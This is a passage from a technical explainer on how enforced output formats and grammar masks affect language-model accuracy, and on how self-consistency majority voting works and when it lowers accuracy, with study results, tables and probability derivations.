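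The tests covered 144 combinations of six open-weight models, three tasks, four formats and two mask settings. In 72 of them the model was significantly less accurate than when it answered freely, and in 4 it was significantly more accurate. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about seven significant results in 144 tests. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in the logic puzzles and 6 in the science questions, though a real loss is harder to detect in the science set because it has 198 questions.

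With the fullest prompt, which had both the grammar and the examples, the request for a format cost 3.9 percentage points on average. The mask cost a further 1.6. This table averages over all the prompts, tasks and formats:

| Model | Free answers | Change with format in prompt | Change with prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
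| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, free answers were 61.5 per cent accurate. Requesting a format lowered accuracy to 57.3 per cent, and adding the mask lowered it to 55.7 per cent while raising the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Models that ignored the requested format therefore lost accuracy too. In a separate count, 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant effect already showed it without the mask.

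Lee and colleagues think asking for a fixed format makes models reason differently, often more briefly. In about 110,000 pairs of free-text and formatted answers to the same question, the formatted answer was shorter 71 per cent of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Among the pairs that differed most in length, in either direction, over 40 per cent of the answers that were right in free text were wrong in the fixed format. The study drew one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so some of these changes would also have occurred between two free-text answers. Still, right answers became wrong least often when the two versions were about equally long, with or without a mask.

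The measured loss in accuracy also depends on how researchers score mathematics answers. When a program compared the MATH-500 answers with the key, the average loss was 10.1 points. When a language model instead judged whether two expressions were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss had come from correct answers that the program could not read.

The judge, GPT-5.2, also gave essays and other texts lower marks when the models wrote them in LaTeX. Qwen3 8B's score fell by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging reduced the drop to 10.1 points, so most of it was due to the writing itself.

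### Commercial models

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but no mask enforced it. On the logic puzzles, asking for a format raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok by 1 to 13.5 points, depending on the format. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that each of these two models had solved only in a structured format, and found real reasoning errors in most of the free-form answers. They suggest that the template keeps the model working through the clues in order.

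The mask caused one sharp drop, in GPT-5.4 nano. The model did well with enforced JSON, but on mathematics it lost 59.4 points with enforced XML and 28.7 with enforced LaTeX. It wrote 50 to 90 tokens instead of 130 to 200 and filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent on an XML prompt where GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5. The likely cause is that OpenAI trained the newer model to work under JSON schemas and the training did not carry over to other grammars. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check this.

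### A result that blames the mask

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the mask lowers accuracy more than the schema in the prompt does. They ran six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, first with a plain prompt, then with a JSON schema in the prompt, and then with both the schema and a mask. Qwen2.5 14B solved 76.0 per cent of the problems with the plain prompt, 70.8 with the schema and 47.6 with the schema and mask. Across the six models, adding the schema lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28.

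The three settings may not have been scored the same way. The masked scores are identical to the paper's main results, where an answer had to be both right and valid, while the scores without a mask count right answers only. But invalid replies can explain only a small part of the gap, since in a separate run over 90 per cent of the masked replies were valid for each of four models.

Mathematical notation could explain more of the drop in accuracy. A grading program may fail to recognise a correct answer written in an unexpected notation, as Lee and colleagues found with the same 500 problems. JSON also gives the backslash a special meaning, and every LaTeX command begins with one, so a JSON parser can corrupt a fraction written as `\frac`.

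GSM8K avoids this problem because its answers are whole numbers. Reddy and colleagues found that, compared with asking for the format in the prompt, the mask raised the share of GSM8K answers that were both correct and valid for five of the six models. For the largest model, the share fell from 91.1 to 86.4 per cent. Their own GSM8K results are hard to reconcile with a mask routinely lowering scores by 9 to 28 points. Lee and colleagues applied one scoring rule to every setting, which makes theirs the safer estimate. They also tested newer models, and a mask may well lower accuracy more in older ones.

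### Holding the prompt and the format equal

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim that a mask does no harm if the constrained and unconstrained models get the same prompt and must produce the same format. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve the tasks and one only to reformat answers. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder, eight-name version of Last Letter, and problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition.

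They divide the rules that a mask can enforce into three types:

| Type | What it restricts | Example from the study | Example for the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format constraint | the structure of the output | a JSON object with any text as the answer | an object with the field `total_due` |
| Validity constraint | the answers that are possible | exactly four letters | a number that is not negative |
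| Reasoning constraint | how the model reasons | start with "Let's think step by step" | list the tax before the total |

When the mask enforced both the format and validity constraints, it matched or beat free decoding in every comparison that used the same prompt and format. However, as in their proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error. Without a mask, Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K in JSON, probably because it added code fences, which Galeone and colleagues had also seen it do.

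The published figures allow a rough check of what a more lenient parser would change. This table covers GSM8K with JSON replies that have a reasoning field. The last column divides the right answers by the readable ones, and the masked scores include the validity constraint:

| Model | Readable, no mask / mask | Right, no mask / mask | Right among readable, no mask / mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% / 100% | 0% / 86.7% | – / 87% |
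| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% / 99.9% | 42.1% / 71.8% | 72% / 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% / 99.8% | 56.7% / 90.9% | 91% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.2% / 98.2% | 91.2% / 91.9% | 93% / 94% |

Among readable replies, the share of correct answers is nearly the same with and without the mask. The mask's large gains for Llama and Qwen3 8B come from replies that would otherwise have been unreadable. If a lenient parser could read those replies, and they were correct about as often as the others, nearly all of the mask's advantage would disappear, but it would still appear to do little harm to these models' accuracy.

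The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored zero on Last Letter in JSON without a mask and 9.8 per cent with one, but it is doubtful that the mask made its answers more accurate. Its replies averaged 192 tokens without the mask and 73 with it, and Nguyen and colleagues report that one common failure was to reason in ordinary prose and put the JSON at the end. If the longer replies followed that pattern, many may have contained the right letters, because the same model scored 54.2 per cent when the prompt told it to reason in prose first. With a more lenient parser, the model could then have scored much higher without the mask than with it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that counting such replies as failures seems harsh, but respond that a developer who would accept them should write a grammar that allows them.

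Validity constraints can correct some mistakes in the answer itself, which a format constraint cannot. In one Last Letter example, the model correctly listed the last letters of four names as o, y, a and a, then wrote the answer as "oya". A rule requiring exactly four letters turned this into "oyaa". When Llama 3 8B reasoned in prose before answering, the format constraint left its score at 53.6 per cent and the validity constraint raised it to 71.0. A better parser could have achieved part of this gain, since the only problem with some answers was spaces between the letters, but no parser could have recovered the missing letter. Validity constraints do not always help. When Reddy and colleagues required GSM8K answers to be integers instead of text, the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 49.4 to 45.9 per cent.

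Constraining a model's reasoning gave mixed results. Forcing the opening "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on GSM8K by about 2 points, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on AIME from 62.2 to 55.6 per cent, a drop of about two problems out of 30.

The study also tested a mask that conflicted with the prompt. The prompt told four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though every substitute clearly belonged to one of the two labels. Lee and colleagues left out the extreme case, in which a mask is applied but the prompt doesn't mention the format, because the output was incoherent.

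### Letting the model reason first

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer in the schema. This adds reasoning tokens but no extra model call. The open-weight results in *The Format Tax* show that it does not always restore the lost accuracy. The mask also stays active throughout the reasoning.

A second remedy is a formatting pass. The model first answers in ordinary prose, from a prompt that doesn't mention a format, and a second call turns that answer into JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this gave almost the same accuracy as free text for most models. Lee and colleagues found that, compared with a single pass, it significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It also recovered most of the writing quality that Qwen3 32B had lost when writing in LaTeX.

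Converting the answer to the required format in a second pass takes another model call, adds delay and, in one set of tests, used about twice as many tokens. The second pass produces far fewer tokens if it writes only the answer field, but the model still has to read the first answer. The conversion can also fail. When the prompt included a grammar for LaTeX but no examples, Qwen3 8B's score on the logic puzzles fell by 36 points with two passes, slightly more than with one.

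Other methods switch from free text to a mask within a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, when the software turns on the mask. The triggers in the October experiments were the end marker and a padding token. When the model produces either one, the software has it write the JSON answer before the reply ends. This added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. The developer needs control over the decoder, though, and should limit the length of the free text in case the trigger never comes.

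CRANE achieves something similar by extending the grammar. It adds a rule that allows free reasoning before the structured answer, so the output still follows a grammar but the model can reason for as many steps as it needs. The model can also move back and forth between free and constrained text. CRANE makes one call, and the extra tokens are again the reasoning. Reddy and colleagues point out a limit that also applies to trigger tokens. If the receiving program needs JSON from the first character, as with many tool calls, nothing may come before the brace, and the method becomes ordinary constrained decoding. A developer can avoid this by having software remove the reasoning before passing the reply on.

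Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a formatting pass in which the model first writes a free draft. The same model or a smaller one then rewrites the draft as valid output, with a mask applied. They expect this to help because the draft raises the allowed mass, which is the total probability the model gives to tokens the mask permits. A model about to answer in prose gives an opening brace a very low probability. Once the solution is written and only the formatting remains, it gives the brace a much higher probability, so the mask changes less. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the average allowed mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

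In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, using a schema that holds only the answer. Constrained decoding returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, the result of the first step. When the model wrote a draft first, it returned the correct answer, 14. The draft raised the probability the model gave to tokens the schema allows, but it also let the model work out the remaining steps, so the example doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the correct answer.

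On GSM8K, where the schema did have a place for the steps, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 86.4 to 95.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B. For four models tested on MATH-500 with one GPU, the two calls took 13 to 46 per cent longer than constrained decoding alone.

Part of the gain from drafting comes from the additional tokens. When both methods were limited to 600 tokens in total, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 17.4 per cent of MATH-500 with a draft and 14.0 per cent without one. With no such limit, it solved 38.2 per cent with a draft and 15.0 per cent without. The second call rarely repairs a bad draft. It turned a wrong draft into a right answer at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and it lost 16 to 27 per cent of the right ones. The model only had to copy those answers, so the loss is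 another sign that the scoring program missed some of them.

Reasoning models may not need any of these methods. In Lee and colleagues' tests, letting models think before the visible answer almost removed the loss caused by requiring a format. The formats lowered Qwen3 32B's scores by at most about 1 point per task compared with free answers that also followed thinking. The model used a similar number of thinking tokens whatever the format, and it rarely mentioned the format while thinking. But 11 of 72 combinations were significantly worse than answers given without thinking, and thinking did not restore the quality of the writing. Reddy and colleagues report a less favourable case. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 63.2 per cent of MATH-500 without a required format, 51.2 per cent with a mask on the final answer, and 62.6 per cent when a second model rewrote its draft.

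Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these remedies on Last Letter, all with the format and validity constraints:

| Model | Reasoning field first | Trigger token | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

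A reasoning field barely helps the first three models here, but for the other three it works nearly as well as the alternatives or better. The trigger token does about as well as two passes and needs only one call, so it is the better choice for developers who run the model and can change the decoder. Those using a commercial service without that control can make a second call instead.

### Prompt, mask, size and generation

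The prompt can affect accuracy far more than the mask does. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0 per cent on Last Letter in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 77 per cent in Kurt's, both times in masked JSON with a reasoning field first. Kurt's prompt contained a worked example that went through the names one letter at a time, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt had no example. A good example does not always prevent a loss of accuracy, since Lee and colleagues still found losses with two examples in the prompt. Even so, a developer who sees poor results in JSON should check the prompt before concluding that the mask is the cause.

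When the prompt describes the format and leaves room for reasoning, the mask usually changes accuracy by a point or two. The clearest exceptions are GPT-5.4 nano with XML and LaTeX, and perhaps the older models in Reddy and colleagues' study. If a program has to read the reply, the mask usually changes the share of usable answers by much more.

Larger models tend to lose less accuracy, but size alone is a poor predictor. The prompt lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen3 32B and 6.6 for Qwen3 8B, a model a quarter of the size. The model's generation seems to matter more. On Last Letter, the gap between a reasoning field and a trigger token was 55 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 6 for the newer Qwen3.5 2B. But recent models don't always have small gaps, as SmolLM3, released in 2025, had one of 63 points. On harder questions, with eight names instead of four, the gap for Qwen3.5 2B grew to 18 points,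 while the gap for Qwen3.5 27B was about 3.

OpenAI's models show the same trend, though on different tests. Asking for a JSON schema in the prompt lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on GSM8K by 27 points and GPT-4o mini's by 7. On harder tasks, GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5. The companies do not explain what changed, though training on structured output is the most obvious possible cause. The commercial models in these studies are mostly small, cheap versions, and several have since been replaced by newer ones. The schemas were also small, usually with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the results may not hold for forms with dozens of fields.

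## How does self-consistency pick an answer, and why can it help?

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues define it, samples m replies to one prompt, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If a(i) is the answer extracted from reply i, the winner is the answer a with the largest value of

votes(a) = Σ 1[a(i) = a],

where the sum runs over the m replies and the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not.

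### Adding up the routes to an answer

A model gives a probability to each whole reply, which consists of a chain of thought r and an answer a. The probability that the model ends at a by any route is the sum over all chains:

P(a) = Σ P(r, a).

Statisticians call this marginalising over r. Suppose that for the plumber's invoice, the most probable single chain has a probability of 0.20, but it overlooks the deposit and reaches the wrong total, 960.00. Four other chains, each with a probability of 0.15, reach the correct total of 760.00 in different ways, giving it a combined probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding follows only one chain, and here it may well follow the wrong one.

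Real chains can run to hundreds of tokens, and each is so improbable that listing them all and adding up their probabilities to get P(a) is impractical. Sampling can estimate P(a) instead, because an answer's expected share of the votes equals P(a).

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

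Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A chain can go wrong on Henry's trip in many ways, which lead to different numbers. However, the chains behind the winning answer can contain errors. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany, PaLM correctly answered no in one sample after comparing two slightly wrong population figures, and the vote counts such a reply in full.

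### Putting answers in a common form

Suppose five replies end with "18", "18.0", "$18", "20" and "20". A program that compares the exact text counts one vote for each of the first three and two for "20", so it returns 20, although three of the five replies gave 18. The program therefore has to normalise the answers, converting equivalent ones to the same form, before it counts them.

Wang and colleagues asked for replies that ended with "The answer is ..." and used a simple parser to extract the answer. For arithmetic, the parser took the first number after those words, so it read "The answer is $18" as 18. For general-knowledge questions, it took all the text after them.

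A parser can also merge answers that differ. If it drops every unit, 18 dollars and 18 cents become the same vote. If it takes the first number, it reads "The answer is 3 dozen, or 36" as 3. The programmer also has to decide whether 33.3 matches 33.33, and whether a reply with no readable answer counts as a vote. That last choice can matter even in multiple-choice tests. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. After Althoubi removed the replies that matched none of the options, four different answers remained.

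### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models from Google and OpenAI, sampling 40 replies per question. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. This table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote among 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 |
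| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

These scores are now out of date. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) reports that OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini missed only 3 of 96 GSM8K problems with a single sample, which leaves few errors for a vote to correct.

The gains were smallest where the model was weakest. On the Last Letter task, UL2 scored zero with both greedy decoding and voting, because voting cannot select an answer that the model almost never produces.

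Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of combining many outputs. With LaMDA on GSM8K, they put the prompt's worked examples into 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took a vote. That raised accuracy from 17.1 to only 19.2 per cent, compared with 27.7 for 40 samples from one prompt. Voting among beam search outputs did worse than voting among samples, probably, they thought, because the beam search outputs were too similar. Keeping only the sample to which the model gave the highest probability helped much less than voting, as expected if the benefit comes from adding up several routes to the same answer.

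### Should some votes count for more?

The model's own probabilities seem an obvious way to weight the votes. Wang and colleagues compared several rules with PaLM on GSM8K:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain count | 74.4 |
| Sum of probabilities, normalised for length | 74.1 |
| Sum of probabilities, not normalised | 59.9 |
| Average probability, not normalised | 56.3 |
| Average probability, normalised for length | 22.1 |

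The unnormalised sum does badly because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long replies get tiny weights. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token reply has a probability of about 0.005 and a 100-token reply about 0.00003. One short reply then outweighs 190 long ones, whatever their answers are. Normalising for length replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both replies.

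After normalisation, PaLM's replies had nearly equal weights, so the weighted sum was almost the same as a plain count. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that PaLM's probabilities did not distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones. Averaging divides each answer's total weight by its number of votes. This removes the most useful information, which is how often the answer appeared, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears 30 times.

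Later measures of confidence have done little better. Althoubi tested seven of them as vote weights, with eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain count after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time.

### Two possible answers

The effect of voting is easiest to calculate when a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no. Suppose each sample is right with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. A vote among five samples is right if at least three of them are:

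- Three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- Four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- Five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so voting raises the chance of a right answer from 60 to 68.3 per cent. If each sample has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the same calculation shows that voting lowers the chance to 31.7 per cent.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated such probabilities for groups of human voters. If each voter has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority is right 75.3 per cent of the time with 11 voters and 97.9 per cent with 101. The improvement is slow when voters are barely better than chance. At 0.51 each, the majority is right only 73.7 per cent of the time even with 1,001 voters.

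### Many possible answers

With more than two answers, the correct one only has to be more common than each wrong answer taken separately. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, the effect of voting depends on how the other 60 per cent is divided. The table gives the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random (the value for 101 votes in the last row is an approximation):

| Wrong answers | 1 sample | 5 votes | 101 votes | In the limit |
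|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 0.60 | 40% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| Six, with 0.10 each | 40% | 60% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| One with 0.45, the rest too rare to repeat | 40% | 45% | 29% | 0% |

The last row shows that a small trial can mislead. Five votes help a little because rare answers seldom win, which leaves a nearly even contest between the top two. With more votes, the slightly more common wrong answer wins more often, and somewhere past 20 votes accuracy falls below that of a single sample.

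The second row is close to what Wang and colleagues hoped for, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found evidence of the same effect in a real model. They analysed 256 samples from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27 per cent of the time, and the vote was right on 45 per cent of the problems. But the model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20 per cent of the problems. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with its errors scattered across different answers.

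### Do wrong answers still scatter in reasoning models?

Althoubi tested the hypothesis on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured collision, the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical. In the three rows of the table above, collision would be 1, 0.17 and 0.56.

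With reasoning on, collision was higher for both models on all five sets of questions. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Selection could explain part of this increase, because a model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be on unusual questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes had made at least two errors. Collision was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

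A reasoning model's wrong answers thus scatter less than Wang and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent on average. When at least half the samples are right, the correct answer usually wins the vote however the errors are spread. Althoubi found that these two effects on the overall benefit of voting roughly cancelled out.

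### The vote converges on the model's most probable answer

By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches P(a), its probability under the chosen model, prompt and temperature, as the number of samples grows. If one answer is more probable than every other, voting therefore converges on that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Over a whole test, accuracy approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the statistical term "mode" for the most common value. Extra samples cannot raise it. *CITE* (2026) develops a test for when sampling can stop and makes the same distinction, guaranteeing that an answer is the model's most probable one but not that it is correct.

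How quickly the vote settles depends on the gap between the leading answer and its rivals. Let p₁ be the probability of the leader and pₐ that of a rival, a. The rival ties with the leader or overtakes it with a probability of at most

(1 − (√p₁ − √pₐ)²)^m.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that needs only elementary probability. Let D be the leader's votes minus the rival's. Each sample raises D by 1 with probability p₁, lowers it by 1 with probability pₐ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rival ties or overtakes the leader if D ends at zero or below.

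1. Take any number x above 1 and consider x^(−D). This is always positive, and it is at least 1 exactly when D is zero or below.
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity is at least 1 cannot exceed its average. The average of x^(−D) is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a tie or an upset.
3. Each sample multiplies x^(−D) by 1/x, by x or by 1. Because the samples are independent, the average after m of them is (p₁/x + pₐx + 1 − p₁ − pₐ)^m.
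4. The bound holds for every x, so one can choose the x that makes it smallest, which is √(p₁/pₐ). The first two terms then both equal √(p₁pₐ), and the bracket becomes 1 − p₁ − pₐ + 2√(p₁pₐ). This is the same as 1 − (√p₁ − √pₐ)².

If the leader has probability 0.4 and the rival 0.3, the bracket is about 0.9928, and the bound falls to 1 per cent after about 640 samples. Adding up the bounds for each rival covers all of them at once. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses a simpler version that depends only on the gap between the two probabilities, exp(−m(p₁ − pₐ)²/2), and would require about 920 samples for the same 1 per cent bound.

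Both figures are cautious. List and Goodin calculated exact probabilities for four options with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares the chance that the leader fails to win outright with the bound for its closest rival:

| Votes | Exact chance of failure | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 48.8% | 92.4% |
| 51 | 23.0% | 69.2% |
| 101 | 12.7% | 48.3% |
| 301 | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| 601 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

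The bound is still useful because it shrinks at the right rate as m grows. Li and Long cite a proof by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan that its exponent is exact, so no bound of this kind can shrink faster.

The number of samples needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, as *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) also proves. If the rival has 0.35 instead of 0.3, the gap is half as wide and the bound reaches 1 per cent only at about 2,760 samples, over four times as many. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rough estimate that with 64 votes, a more typical number, one can be 95 per cent confident of identifying the leader only if the top two shares differ by at least about 0.25.

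The same formula applies when the model's most likely answer is wrong. The correct answer is then the rival, and its chance of winning the vote shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The next section covers how often the most likely answer is wrong in practice.

### The jury theorem and shared blind spots

Writers on self-consistency often justify it with a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 about juries that decide between two options by majority vote. If each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent, then a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. List and Goodin extended the result to votes among many options, where each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other.

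Independence is hard to achieve among people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jurors who never confer can still make the same mistakes, because they have heard the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. One can restore independence by considering only cases with exactly the same evidence. But in some of those cases a lying witness will seem honest, making each juror more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other condition.

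For a given question, samples from a language model are independent, because the software makes new random choices for each one and doesn't give the model the other samples as input. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate sessions with the same Llama model, and found that the correlation due to differences between sessions was about 0.0007, practically zero. Across questions, however, samples tend to be right or wrong together, because some questions are hard for the model every time. For Llama 3 models on two mathematics tests, the correlation between two samples for the same question was between 0.4 and 0.6.

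Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time on average. If it had the same chance of being right on every question and its samples were independent, a majority vote among 11 samples would be right 98.8 per cent of the time. But suppose its chance of being right is 95 per cent on four-fifths of the questions and 20 per cent on the rest. The average is still 80 per cent, and the correlation between samples is 0.56, within the range that Bay and Yearick measured. The vote is now almost always right on the easy questions but right only about 1 per cent of the time on the hard ones, so the ten extra samples raise overall accuracy only from 80 to 80.2 per cent.

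All samples come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they share the model's systematic errors. If a plumber labels the deposit in a way that the model usually takes for a charge, most of the samples will add it to the total. Although each sample is drawn independently, drawing more only makes it clearer which answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on an entry in the AIMO 3 mathematics competition, describes the problem in terms of effective votes. If ρ is the correlation between errors, m samples are worth

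m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6. Bay and Yearick use the same formula but argue that it answers a different question, namely how precisely the samples measure a model's average accuracy on a test. It does not describe the vote on a single question. In the yes-or-no example, 11 samples would count as 1.7 effective votes, yet the vote is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

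In the competition entry, each voter used a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, to make the errors less alike. The report concludes that this did not work and that the ability of the underlying model mattered far more. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine models acted as judges and their errors had a correlation of about 0.39. By the formula, their nine votes were worth about two independent votes.

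## When does voting make answers worse?

As the number of samples grows, the majority vote converges on the model's most probable answer. When that answer is wrong, voting makes the output less reliable, because a single sample might have been right.

### Worse on most questions, better on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens. The study used two small models that are not reasoning models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the 198 GPQA science questions, each with four options. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from each model and compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote, question by question:

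| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a test has ten questions. A single sample is right 15 per cent of the time on six of them, 60 per cent of the time on three, and always on the last, for an average of 37 per cent. Suppose also that the model's most common answer to each of the first six is wrong. With enough votes, accuracy falls to zero on those six and rises to 100 per cent on the next three, which brings the average to 40 per cent.

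With four options, voting can also raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If the right answer loses the vote, some wrong answer is more common, so the right answer's share is below 50 per cent and voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points. The right answer can win with a share just above 25 per cent, and voting then raises accuracy by almost 75 points.

The figures of 56.6 and 65.7 per cent count a loss of one point the same as a loss of 47. They also depend heavily on how hard the test is. With 64 votes, accuracy on most questions ends up close to zero or 100 per cent, so a question usually counts as worse if the vote gets it wrong but a single sample is ever right. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 56.6 per cent of questions that counted as worse. Llama barely beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Fewer questions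 would count as worse for a model that found the test easier.

Bahuguna chose the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. On those 151, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3 per cent of questions for Qwen and 65.6 per cent for Llama, and Qwen's average accuracy stayed at 31.8 per cent. Across all 198 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share on which voting lowered Qwen's accuracy is 49.5 to 63.6 per cent, so the true share could be slightly under half. Voting lowered accuracy most often on chemistry questions for both models.

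### Rules for deciding when to vote

A developer who knew on which questions voting would lower accuracy could take a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimated the upper limit of this approach by using the answer key to pick the best number of samples, from 1 to 64, for each question. This raised accuracy to 48.6 per cent for Qwen and 44.0 per cent for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because each number was chosen and scored on the same samples, and Bahuguna puts the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, though, even a perfect rule can only restore a single sample's chance of being right, which is below one half.

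Without an answer key, the rule needs another signal, and Bahuguna first tried agreement among samples. The software drew eight samples and returned the answer that at least six shared. If there was no such answer, it held the full vote. Accuracy was 36.8 per cent for Qwen and 31.2 per cent for Llama, almost exactly the same as with the full vote. The rule used fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but none of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried raised accuracy meaningfully.

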